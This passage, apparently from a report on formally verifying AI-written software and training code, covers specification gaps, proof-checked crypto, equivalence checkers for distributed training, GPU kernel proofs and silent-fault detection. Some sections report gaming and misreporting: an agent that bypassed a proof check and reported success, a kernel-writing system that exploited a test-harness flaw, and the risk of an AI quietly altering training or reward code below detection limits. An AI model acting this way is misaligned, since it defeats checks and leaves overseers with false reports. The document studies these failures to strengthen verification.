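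The theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require any output, so a kernel that froze immediately would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to check that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out data leaking from one process to another, which would matter for an inference server that handles requests from many customers on the same machine. Finally, the proof assumes that other cores see a core's writes to memory in the order it made them, but the RISC-V standard allows some chips to reorder writes.

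### Numerical and fast-changing code

These projects provide much less evidence about numerical code. The processor that Fang and Xiong's agent imitated has no floating-point instructions. A matrix routine could be proved never to crash and still fill its output with "not a number", because such results don't normally stop a program. A more useful theorem would limit how far the computed result can be from the exact one, but somebody would first have to decide how much error is acceptable. That may depend on what the numbers are for, and small errors can add up over the many steps of a training run. AI systems may be good at proving such limits, but their success with parsers and operating systems doesn't show that they are.

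A proof about a binary is hard to keep up to date when the code changes quickly, because it applies only to those exact bytes, and even a small edit to the source can move much of the machine code to new addresses. The Signal proof took four weeks, while a company's training code may change many times a day. Developers can reuse lemmas about the parts that stay the same if they organise the proof so that it doesn't depend on fixed addresses. Vero's results suggest that agents don't yet reliably organise proofs this way.

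However, rewriting a large proof has become more practical. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved the whole xv6 development from Rocq to Lean. For now, full proofs seem most worthwhile for code that changes rarely and that many programs depend on, such as an operating-system kernel or a sandbox. For code that changes every day, it usually takes less work to check each result or translation.

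## Writing the specification

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people want.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The table shows some attempts to repair the specification.

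| Specification | A wrong program that still meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| The output is in order, and every number in it comes from the input | Always returns an empty list |
| The output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | Turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] |
| The output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input | None |

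"Rearrangement" means that each number appears exactly as often in the output as in the input. Only one list is both in order and a rearrangement of the input, so the last specification fully determines the output.

Experts can miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the output to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty output always satisfies it. Requiring a value to be in the output if and only if it is in both lists fixes this.

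A specification can also assume something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers gave an AI translator the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator wrote a Lean statement in which *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

### Defects that survived 49,280 proofs

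In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for formal analysis. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.8. They built encryption and signature algorithms, including some meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers; the TLS, IKEv2 and SSH protocols for secure connections; a certificate authority; and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system.

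The collection came to 77,700 lines, including one data structure that a person had written. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, broke the specifications into 49,280 statements, each of which has a machine-checked proof. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

The proofs differ greatly in strength. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, they show that the code computes the right function. For all the post-quantum algorithms and most of the protocol code, they show only that the code never overflows an integer, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it.

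Two defects survived the proofs. One was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys that comes in several sizes. The encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The proofs covered only run-time errors, so they all succeeded. The code also matched the official test values for the smallest size, and only those for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

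The other defect was in SSH. The standard defines each session key as

HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ session ID),

where *K* is the shared secret, *H* is a hash of the opening exchange, *X* is a letter that identifies the key, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The agent swapped *H* and *X*. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening handshake, which doesn't use these keys. But the first encrypted packet failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had written both ends of the connection with the same mistake, they would have understood each other perfectly.

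A specification that included these details of the standards would have exposed both defects. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose. Many companies could then share the work of checking each one.

In another case, an agent that couldn't complete some proofs bypassed the check and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the project introduced a rule against it, but the behaviour came back in a different form. Philipp concludes that an agent can be trusted to achieve only what its feedback reliably tests. A check is weak if the author of the code can switch off part of it, even if the prover it uses is excellent.

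The agents' version of FrodoKEM took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version with the same kind of proof. The agents' version therefore took about a fortieth of the human time, or about a twentieth if one counts review and preparing the agents' instructions. This is only one comparison, so the saving is a rough estimate.

### Permitted choices and timing leaks

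Chlipala warns about specifications that allow many outcomes, because the program can then produce harmful ones. Suppose a company's email server must list an employee's messages, and the specification allows any order. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a reply that meets the specification could still carry about 21 bits of hidden information, for instance about the boss's inbox. Similarly, a compiler that serves many customers could reveal one customer's code to another through its choice among correct translations. Chlipala advises imagining one's worst enemy making each choice that the specification leaves open.

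The standard way to rule out such leaks is called *noninterference*. Write *v* ~ *w* if two states of the server agree on everything the employee is allowed to see, and let *out*(*w*) be the server's reply in state *w*. The requirement is

*v* ~ *w* ⇒ *out*(*v*) = *out*(*w*).

This compares two possible runs, so nobody can establish it by inspecting replies one at a time.

Chlipala also warns that a specification covering only replies leaves out timing. The server might give the same reply in both states but take longer when the boss's inbox is full. The specification can include the reply time in *out*, but a spy who rents space on the same machine may still be able to run a program that detects when the server writes to memory. A proof rules out leaks only through the signals that the specification includes. Philipp's agents proved nothing about timing, but they used two testing tools to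 look for suspicious variations in it.

Allowing no choice at all would prevent leaks through the choice of output, but it would also stop a compiler from finding new optimisations. Chlipala instead proposes a menu *F* of deterministic behaviours, each acceptable on its own. The system picks one and keeps to it:

∃*f* ∈ *F*. ∀*x*. *out*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

For the email server, *x* is the employee's own messages, and the menu might contain "sort by date", "sort by sender" and "sort by size", with a fixed rule for ties. The order of the two symbols at the start matters. The weaker statement

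∀*x*. ∃*f* ∈ *F*. *out*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)

lets the server switch between the three orders from one request to the next and so send a signal. Under the stronger statement, the only signal left is the initial choice, which carries less than two bits. The server can avoid even that by choosing without using any secret data. One of Chlipala's own projects applies this rule to compilers so that they don't introduce timing leaks.

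The menu works well when people can judge every item on it, as with ways of sorting email. Chlipala also imagines a menu of factory designs that all respect human rights, but nobody knows how to write that condition in a formal language.

### Translating ordinary language into logic

Most specifications start as a request in ordinary language. *Autoformalisation* means having an AI system translate such text into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026) that doing this faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

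Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, … with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, *pₑ*, the textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *pₑ*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *xₖ*) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *xₖ*. It then defines *r* as 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

A faithful translator has to decide whether *n* exists, even though the remark looks trivial. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, then no such *n* or *r* exists, and the translator should refuse to translate the remark.

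1. For a single value of *n*, deciding whether the equation has a solution can be as hard as the halting problem.
2. Suppose the translator could somehow solve the halting problem. It could then test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it would stop if it found a suitable *n*.
3. If no suitable *n* exists, this search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues show that when *k* is at least 9, no other method can decide every case either.

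A translator can still produce something that Lean accepts. For the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the equation always has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so the textbook's *n* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts it although the original remark is meaningless.

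The argument has much the same weakness as the argument against verification from Rice's theorem. It concerns a translator that must handle every text, but a company needs specifications only for particular programs. The translator could require a proof that *n* exists before using it, and refuse the text otherwise. It would then refuse some meaningful texts, as a sound checker rejects some good programs. A human translator would face the same difficulty with the textbook.

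In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make an argument that applies to every specification. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal request requires a formal version of the request, but then somebody has to check that this version matches the original. The process can end only when a person judges that a formal statement means what they want.

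People need to review only the statement and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything needed to state its main theorems into 170 lines, less than 1% of the project, although these lines also use definitions from Mathlib. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, the proofs were 379 times as long as the statements.

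Short statements can still be hard to review. The files with OpenAI's statements introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's versions. The statement for one result, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, is only 223 lines long. Four weeks after its release, mathematicians still disagreed about whether the formal result meant what OpenAI said it did. Kallel and El Louadi point out that very few people know both the conjecture's field and Lean well enough to judge.

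Software can require much more reading, as the Signal proof did, because its definitions may describe a processor, an operating system and a protocol. Doing this review early helps. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers compared each formal statement with its mathematical source as a separate stage, and the project kept the final statements apart from the proofs.

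AI translations need this review because many of them are wrong. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, one Lean user examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as done, and found none accurate. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful.

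Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version. The two sometimes use different arguments, and one estimate in the Lean version is weaker. These differences matter to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, but they still know that the Lean theorem is true. They matter less for software, because the computer runs the program and not the written explanation.

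### Asking the user and attacking the draft

Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for turning what a user wants into statements that a machine can check, from single test cases to full specifications. For example, "remove duplicates" could mean turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or into [1, 3, 4]. A system called TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and finds inputs for which their outputs differ. The user then picks the right output. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The tasks were short benchmark problems, so the benefit for large systems is unknown.

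Software can also test a specification before anyone writes the program. A good specification should accept known correct outputs and reject altered ones. This kind of test exposed the empty-list gap in the "strong" specification. But partial specifications miss a lot. On a collection of real bugs in Java projects, AI-written conditions on outputs caught only one in eight.

A tougher test of a specification is to have other agents attack it. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real programming tasks, mostly bug reports. AI auditors tried to write a wrong program that met each specification, or to find correct behaviour that it forbade. The verifier also had to reject the original faulty code.

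The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write the specifications itself. Only 56% passed a similar audit, and most of the others omitted part of the required behaviour. The next table shows how often Claude's code passed the hidden tests, with ranges where the researchers tried three verifiers.

| What Claude had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The task description only | 85.0% |
| A verifier and a specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
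| The places in the code that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped a lot, but Claude gained nothing from writing its own, probably because any misreading of the task went into both the specification and the program.

These audits have limits. Ma and colleagues had a correct fix for every task, which helped them write and check their specifications, but a company writing new code has no such fix. The auditors are language models, and Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which such models missed a quarter of faulty specifications. Vero's agents could prove that no program met a specification, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof can't show whether a specification is what people want.

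Writing the specification independently of the tests can help. In *SpecGuard* (2026), one agent writes a specification from the task description without seeing the tests, and a machine-checked proof then shows where the specification and the tests disagree. Wherever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can examine that case.

### One specification for a whole kind of task

People can review much less if one rule produces the specifications for many programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* tested this by having AI models translate all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean. For each statement, an ordinary program generated the theorem that the translation is equivalent to the original. People had to review only the general definition of equivalence.

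The models translated 1,237 statements (97%) and proved the translations correct without human help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 39. People solved those six in about 15 hours, not including the time spent building the program that generates the theorems, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

The definition of equivalence that Theorem Labs used requires that each statement follow from the other and that their parts correspond. Without the second condition, any two true statements would be equivalent, so "1 = 1" would count as a translation of "this compiler is correct".

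The same approach works whenever a change is supposed to preserve behaviour. "Behaves as the old version did" is then a ready-made specification, as in translation validation. It can also help with changes that are meant to alter behaviour. Let *D* be the set of inputs that the change should affect. The specification can then require

*new*(*x*) = *old*(*x*) for every *x* outside *D*,

together with a rule for the inputs in *D*. If an AI system changes how a reward routine treats empty answers, for example, people need to review only the new rule for empty answers. This prevents unwanted changes elsewhere, but the new rule may still be wrong.

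### What people can specify about a successor

Some desirable properties of a successor system have precise definitions, though proving them for a large program may still be difficult. Others have no adequate formal definition.

| Property | Formal statement, or what is missing |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every read and write stays within memory that the program may use |
| Access limits | The program opens only listed files and contacts only listed addresses |
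| Equivalence to a reference | For every input, the new program gives the same output as the old one, or one within a stated error |
| Secrecy | Nothing on a stated list of observable signals depends on secret data |
| Honesty | Missing: a definition of what a model believes and of what its sentences claim |
| Harmlessness | Missing: a model of how its answers affect people, and agreement on what counts as harm |

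The properties that people can state mostly concern the code around the model. Even for that code, Lahiri lists as an open problem what a condition on a machine learning pipeline's outputs should mean. Honesty and harmlessness concern what the trained model does with its inputs, and people usually judge them case by case.

A company can replace a vague statement with a narrower one that it can prove. For example, it could prove that the inference server never sends an answer that a harm classifier scores above 0.1. But that theorem would still hold if the classifier gave a low score to instructions for building a weapon.

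## Verifying training code

Much of training code does quickly, on thousands of chips, what a short, slow program could do on one. The short program is a natural specification, which people can review before requiring a proof that the fast code computes the same thing. The table shows what they could specify for each layer of training code. *Tensors* are arrays of numbers, *weights* are the numbers that a model learns, and the *loss* measures how badly the model does on its training examples.

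| Layer | Possible specification | Method that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Same result as a reference definition of the operation, with no conflicting memory accesses | A proof for each kernel |
| Tensor compilers, such as XLA and Triton | The compiled code computes the same function as the source | Proofs of the compiler's rules, or translation validation |
| Gradient computation | The result is the mathematical derivative of the loss | One proof for all programs built from proved operations |
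| Optimiser | Each update follows the published formula | A proof, or recomputing sample updates more precisely |
| Distribution over many chips | Same function as the single-device program | Checking each plan before the run |
| Data handling | The model sees exactly the text that a reference program produces | Comparing every training example |
| Reward computation | Rewards stay in range and depend only on permitted inputs | A restricted language, with a final run-time test |

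### Splitting the work over many devices

The largest models don't fit in one device's memory, so companies divide training across many devices. *Data parallelism* gives each device a different share of the training examples. *Tensor parallelism* splits individual operations between devices, and *pipeline parallelism* puts different layers of the model on different devices. A large run usually combines all three. The parallel program should compute the same function as the single-device program, even if no real device is big enough to run the single-device program.

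Suppose two devices hold equal numbers of examples, and their mean gradients for one weight are 3 and 5. The mean over all the examples is 4. To combine their results, the devices use an operation called *all-reduce*, which adds the numbers from every device and sends each device the total. If the code does not divide that total by 2, the result is 8 instead of 4.

Training continues despite the error. The simplest optimiser subtracts the gradient times a fixed learning rate, so returning 8 instead of 4 has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, and the loss may still fall. The mistake is even harder to notice with the widely used Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the factor of 2 almost cancels.

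The mistake does more harm when it affects only part of the gradient. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe such a bug at ByteDance in *It Takes Two to Entangle*. The model being trained had many "experts", each handling some of the input, and an extra loss term encouraged it to use them evenly. The code didn't divide this term by the number of devices, so with eight devices it would have counted eight times as much as intended.

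Dividing by the number of devices can also be wrong when they hold different numbers of examples. If one device holds one example with gradient 3 and the other holds three examples with mean gradient 5, the correct mean is (1 × 3 + 3 × 5)/4 = 4.5, not 4. Comparing the parallel program with the single-device program exposes both mistakes without anyone having to anticipate them.

### Proving a parallel plan equivalent

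*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes this comparison before training starts. The tool works on *computation graphs*, which list the operations in one training step and the tensors that pass between them. One graph comes from the single-device program and the other from the parallel plan. Both include the gradient computation and the scaling of the loss.

TrainVerify replaces the numbers in the tensors with symbols and uses an SMT solver to look for inputs on which the two graphs disagree. In the example above, let the two mean gradients be *a* and *b*. The solver looks for values that satisfy

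(*a* + *b*)/2 ≠ *a* + *b*,

and *a* = 3, *b* = 5 is a counterexample. If the parallel code does divide by 2, both sides are the same and no counterexample exists.

A real model has far too many numbers for a solver to handle at once, so TrainVerify reduces the problem in two ways.

- It cuts both graphs into matching stages and checks each stage separately. If *f* and *f*′ agree on all inputs, and so do *g* and *g*′, then *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*′(*g*′(*x*)) for every *x*. To find matching places to cut, the tool needs a record of how the plan divided each tensor.
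- It shrinks the tensors. Every entry in a matrix product comes from the same formula, *cᵢⱼ* = Σₖ *aᵢₖbₖⱼ*, so checking a few entries can be enough. The matrices can't shrink too far, though. If the sum had only one term, a mistake in the addition could disappear, so TrainVerify keeps at least two.

Lu and colleagues prove that, for the usual kinds of operation, equivalence at the reduced size implies equivalence at full size. They separately handle some other operations, such as choosing the largest few entries.

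The tool took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, on 8,192 GPUs. It took 9 hours to verify a plan for training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs. Both checks ran on a single machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory, which is little computing compared with a training run that lasts weeks on thousands of GPUs.

The researchers also reproduced 14 real bugs from three training frameworks, and TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. It found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework it was built into. One of them let a plan split a text between devices without splitting the data that marks each word's position, so each device treated its piece as the beginning of the text.

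### Faster checks by rewriting

Later tools avoid most of the solver's work by using algebraic rules to rewrite one graph into the other. Wang and colleagues' tool, Entangle, tries to rebuild the single-device results from the parallel ones using only rearrangement and addition. If the single-device result is 4 and a parallel plan returns 8, the plan fails the check because neither operation turns 8 into 4.

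Entangle can also detect mistakes that leave every tensor the expected size. In another ByteDance bug, the model had to multiply an input *X* by expert weights *A*. The plan split *X* into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each device should have had a full copy of *A*. Instead, it split *A* as well, so the devices computed *X*₁*A*₁ and *X*₂*A*₂. The full product also includes *X*₁*A*₂ and *X*₂*A*₁, which no device computed.

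*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, which Amazon researchers helped to build. Scalify stores many equivalent forms of both graphs in one data structure, an *e-graph*. Whenever a rule shows that two expressions are equal, Scalify puts them in the same group. The plan passes if the final results of the two graphs end up in the same group. Because most layers of a large model have the same structure, Scalify checks the first of these and reuses the result for the rest.

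Scalify caught 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. The other two known bugs arose outside the graphs.

| Tool | Main method | Graphs tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | SMT solver | Training plans for up to 8,192 GPUs | 8 hours for Llama 3 405B |
| Entangle | Rewriting, one operation at a time | Models such as GPT, Qwen2 and Llama 3 | 10 to 245 seconds |
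| Scalify | Rewriting with an e-graph | Inference on 32 processor cores of Amazon's chips | Under 3 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B |

These times are not directly comparable because Scalify's graphs only ran finished models, without computing gradients, and used far fewer devices. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on Llama 3.1 405B, but Lu and colleagues measured 8 hours for Llama 3 at that size.

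The rewriting tools can reject correct plans. Entangle may do so if developers have merged several operations in the parallel version but not in the original, although Wang and colleagues saw no false alarms in their tests. Scalify relies on 25 general rules that its developers wrote by hand, and an incorrect rule could cause it to accept a faulty plan.

The comparison also depends on the single-device graph being correct. TrainVerify gets both graphs from nnScaler, so if nnScaler converts the model's code incorrectly, the same mistake can appear in both. Even a correct plan relies on the GPU kernels and communication software that carry it out, and none of the three tools checks those.

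### Tests that AI-written GPU kernels can cheat

Developers usually test a GPU kernel by running it on random inputs and comparing its results with those of a trusted version. They have to allow small differences, because two correct kernels may round differently. An AI system that looks for fast code can exploit this tolerance. Suppose a kernel is meant to average a million random numbers between −1 and 1, and the test allows an error of 0.01. A kernel that always returns 0 is extremely fast and will almost certainly pass, because the true average is usually within about 0.001 of 0.

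The test program can have flaws of its own. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speedups from an AI system that wrote GPU kernels. The company soon acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the test program, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) cites later work in which AI-written kernels passed the tests in a widely used benchmark but failed on a broader range of inputs.

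### Proving a kernel correct

A proof about GPU code has to cover every input and every order in which the GPU's threads might run. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents write such proofs in Lean. The specification is a short program in PyTorch, a popular framework for defining AI models.

1. An ordinary program translates the kernel into a Lean model of the GPU. The developers define what each instruction does in advance and compare those definitions with real chips.
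2. LARK proves that the kernel has no *data races*. Programmers use barriers, where threads wait for each other, to divide a kernel into phases. Let *Wᵢ* and *Rᵢ* be the memory locations that thread *i* writes and reads during a phase. For any two different threads *i* and *j*, *Wᵢ* must share no location with *Wⱼ* or *Rⱼ*. The order of the threads then doesn't affect the result, so the rest of the proof can treat them as running one after another.
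3. An agent groups the kernel's instructions into larger steps and loops, and proves that the grouped version behaves the same.
4. Agents prove that these steps compute what the PyTorch program specifies.

Step 2 catches bugs that tests easily miss. A typical matrix multiplication kernel loads part of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the parts and then loads the next ones. Without a barrier before the next load, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower thread is still reading. The kernel may still pass every test if the threads on the test GPU happen to finish in a harmless order.

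GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, verified 10 of 12 simple kernels written in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels that combine several operations. Zhang and colleagues also introduced 42 faults into verified kernels, one at a time, and LARK rejected every faulty version. The proofs take a lot of compute, though. GLM 5.3 read an average of about 315 million tokens for each simple PTX kernel it verified.

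LARK also verified nine of ten kernels from popular open-source projects, after small changes to make them fit the model. In nine of the ten, these changes affected what the code means, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the theorems don't quite cover the originals. The one kernel it didn't verify had a data race, in which one thread read a number while another might be writing it. The race was harmless because the kernel never used that number, but a sound checker must sometimes reject harmless code.

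LARK has a serious gap for untrusted code. It models the GPU as having unlimited memory, so its theorem can hold even for a kernel that returns the right answer but also writes outside the memory it was given. Browne and colleagues therefore check memory accesses with a second tool, VerCors, which could confirm the safety of only 23 of their 30 kernels. At least some of the other seven failed because of missing annotations rather than unsafe code.

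A specialised checker can avoid some of this work. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which has verified matrix multiplications, convolutions and several forms of attention, the operation language models use to relate different parts of a text. Volta is sound, and it is complete for a defined class of kernels. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the class doesn't include every program.

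### Why equal formulas can give different numbers

TrainVerify and LARK both treat numbers as exact, but computers round after almost every operation. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A parallel program often adds numbers in a different order from the single-device program, so the two can give different results even if someone has proved their formulas equal.

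One remedy is to include the order of operations in the specification. Browne and colleagues do this for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and they require a proof that a kernel gives exactly the same result as the reference for every input. This catches differences that a proof using exact arithmetic would miss. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. Floating-point formats have both 0 and −0, and the kernel left −0 unchanged where the reference returned 0. GPT-5.6 Terra used a maximum function that ignores "not a number" values, while the reference passes them on. This second difference matters more because ignoring those values could hide an earlier failure.

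Functions such as the exponential are also hard to verify, because chips calculate them differently and Lean has no exact definition of what each chip does. Browne and colleagues therefore treat the exponential as an unknown function. A kernel passes if it applies this function to the same inputs as the reference and does everything else identically. The checker rejects a kernel that computes eˣ/(1 + eˣ) instead of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), although the two are equal in exact arithmetic.

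Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 30 kernels in the study, and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. With the memory check included, the totals fell to 22 and 11. The equivalence proofs cover a sequential version of each kernel, so they depend on the researchers' own software translating the parallel code correctly. Some of the proofs also depend on an SMT solver being correct.

To allow speedups such as splitting a long sum between threads, a proof can limit the error instead. If *s* is the exact sum of *n* numbers *x*₁, …, *xₙ*, and *ŝ* is the computed sum, then

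|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ (*n* − 1) × *u* × (|*x*₁| + … + |*xₙ*|)

for any order of addition, provided no result is too large for the format. Here *u* is the largest relative error from rounding one result. For 32-bit numbers it is about 0.00000006, so with a million terms the error is at most 6% of the total size of the numbers. Real errors are usually much smaller, because they partly cancel. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, *u* is about 0.004, and the limit reaches 100% at 257 terms. This is one reason why kernels often keep running totals in a more precise format.

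Even with such a limit for each step, errors can build up over a whole run. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) cites a study in which identical training runs, with the same random choices, produced models whose accuracy differed by up to 2.9 percentage points. The practical target for a proof is therefore a single training step.

### Gradients and tensor compilers

Calculus defines what the gradient computation should return. Training frameworks store a derivative rule for each basic operation and use the chain rule to combine them, working backwards from the loss. For example, if the loss is (3*w*)² and *w* = 2, the program first computes *y* = 3*w* = 6 and then *y*² = 36. Working backwards, it multiplies the derivative of *y*², which is 2*y* = 12, by the derivative of 3*w*, which is 3, to get a gradient of 36. Differentiating 9*w*² directly gives the same result, 18*w* = 36.

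A proof can follow the same structure by showing that each stored rule is correct and that the program combines the rules correctly. The result then covers every model built from the operations those rules describe, much as a verified compiler's theorem covers every source program. The specification also has to define the result in cases where calculus doesn't. For example, ReLU has no derivative at 0, and frameworks return a fixed value there by convention.

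The first substantial system of this kind was Certigrad, from *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). It trains models that involve random choices, so a single run can only estimate the gradient. Its developers proved in Lean that these estimates are right on average. When they trained a small model on two processor cores, each pass through the data took 7% longer with Certigrad than with Google's TensorFlow. They found that the proofs added a lot of work but made the system easier to think about, because they no longer had to remember how all the parts fit together. The proofs concern exact numbers, but the program used floating-point arithmetic.

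*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets users define models, run them and prove theorems about them in Lean. It defines tensors with both exact and finite-precision numbers, so users can state theorems about either. It includes a verified gradient computation for the kinds of computation graph it supports. It can run models on GPUs, but the proofs don't cover the GPU code. Browne and colleagues used TorchLean's definitions as the reference for their kernels, which suggests how proofs about different software layers could eventually connect.

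Tensor compilers lie between the model's definition and the GPU kernels. XLA, for example, replaces groups of operations with faster equivalents. Developers can prove each replacement rule once, for tensors of every size, and Zulkifli and colleagues mention work that does this for XLA. The other approach is translation validation, which checks each translated program against its original. Browne and colleagues describe a tool from Gimlet Labs that compares PyTorch programs with Triton kernels using an SMT solver.

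Similar checks can compare two complete implementations of a model. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where one framework often generates the model's answers and another computes the gradients. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, which compares implementations from two popular inference libraries, Transformers and vLLM. Emerge runs both on the same input, looks for tensors with matching values and infers rules that could explain the matches. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new problems that developers confirmed. It proves some rules with an SMT solver but only tests others on random inputs, so a passed check is weaker evidence than a proof.

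### Finding silent faults by comparison

No existing proof covers a whole training system from data to finished model. Amazon instead uses Plumbline, which compares each part of a run with an independent reference. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used it on five new models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued without raising an error, and at least 16 of those were in runs that looked normal from start to finish.

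| Layer | Silent problem | How it showed up |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | The training data left out the signal that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn to stop | Comparison with the model's official data format |
| Distribution | Some weights received eight times their correct gradient, because the code added up the devices' results twice | Comparison of one training step with the official implementation |
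| Optimiser | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed did not | Recomputation of the update with more precise numbers |
| Saving and resuming | The optimiser lost count of its steps after a restart | Comparison of the state before and after |

The optimiser problem shows why a proof over exact numbers isn't enough. The formula was correct and the loss looked normal, but the code stored its weights in bfloat16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart. An update of 0.000005 is much smaller than half that gap, so the result rounds back to the old weight.

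In another case, the software loaded 32 matrices of a model with their rows and columns swapped. The matrices were square, so their sizes still matched. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

Data handling is probably the easiest layer to check thoroughly. Its output is whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, so rounding doesn't matter and the comparison can be exact. Plumbline checks every row of its sample datasets this way. A company could do the same for its real training data and also check that each approved example appears the right number of times.

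Proving to outsiders which data a company used is harder. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to show that it trained a model on a particular dataset while keeping the dataset secret. Someone would still have to check that the records of where the data came from are accurate.

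Gradients need a tolerance. For each part of the model, Plumbline calculates

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ᵣₑ𝒻‖ / ‖*g*ᵣₑ𝒻‖,

where *g* is the gradient under test, *g*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the reference and ‖ ‖ measures overall size. The part fails if *s* is more than four times the normal variation from rounding and repeated runs. In the cases that Wen and colleagues examined, correct code stayed at or below 3.44 times this variation, and code that failed because of a known fault reached at least 4.35. That is a narrow gap, and an AI system that wanted to alter training could try to keep its changes below the limit.

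A coding agent runs Plumbline and chooses its checks, but it can't change the rules for passing them. When a tolerance might hide a particular fault, Plumbline introduces that fault into a copy of the input and passes the code only if the check catches it. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. These precautions make it harder for an agent to report success without earning it, as one of Philipp's agents did, but the results still cover only the inputs and settings that Amazon tested.

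### Reward code

None of these systems verifies the code that computes rewards, even though an AI system could strongly influence its successor by changing that code. Some useful properties are easy to state. The reward should stay between 0 and 1 and depend only on the question, the answer and the approved marking rules. In particular, the model being trained should be unable to alter the program or files that determine its score.

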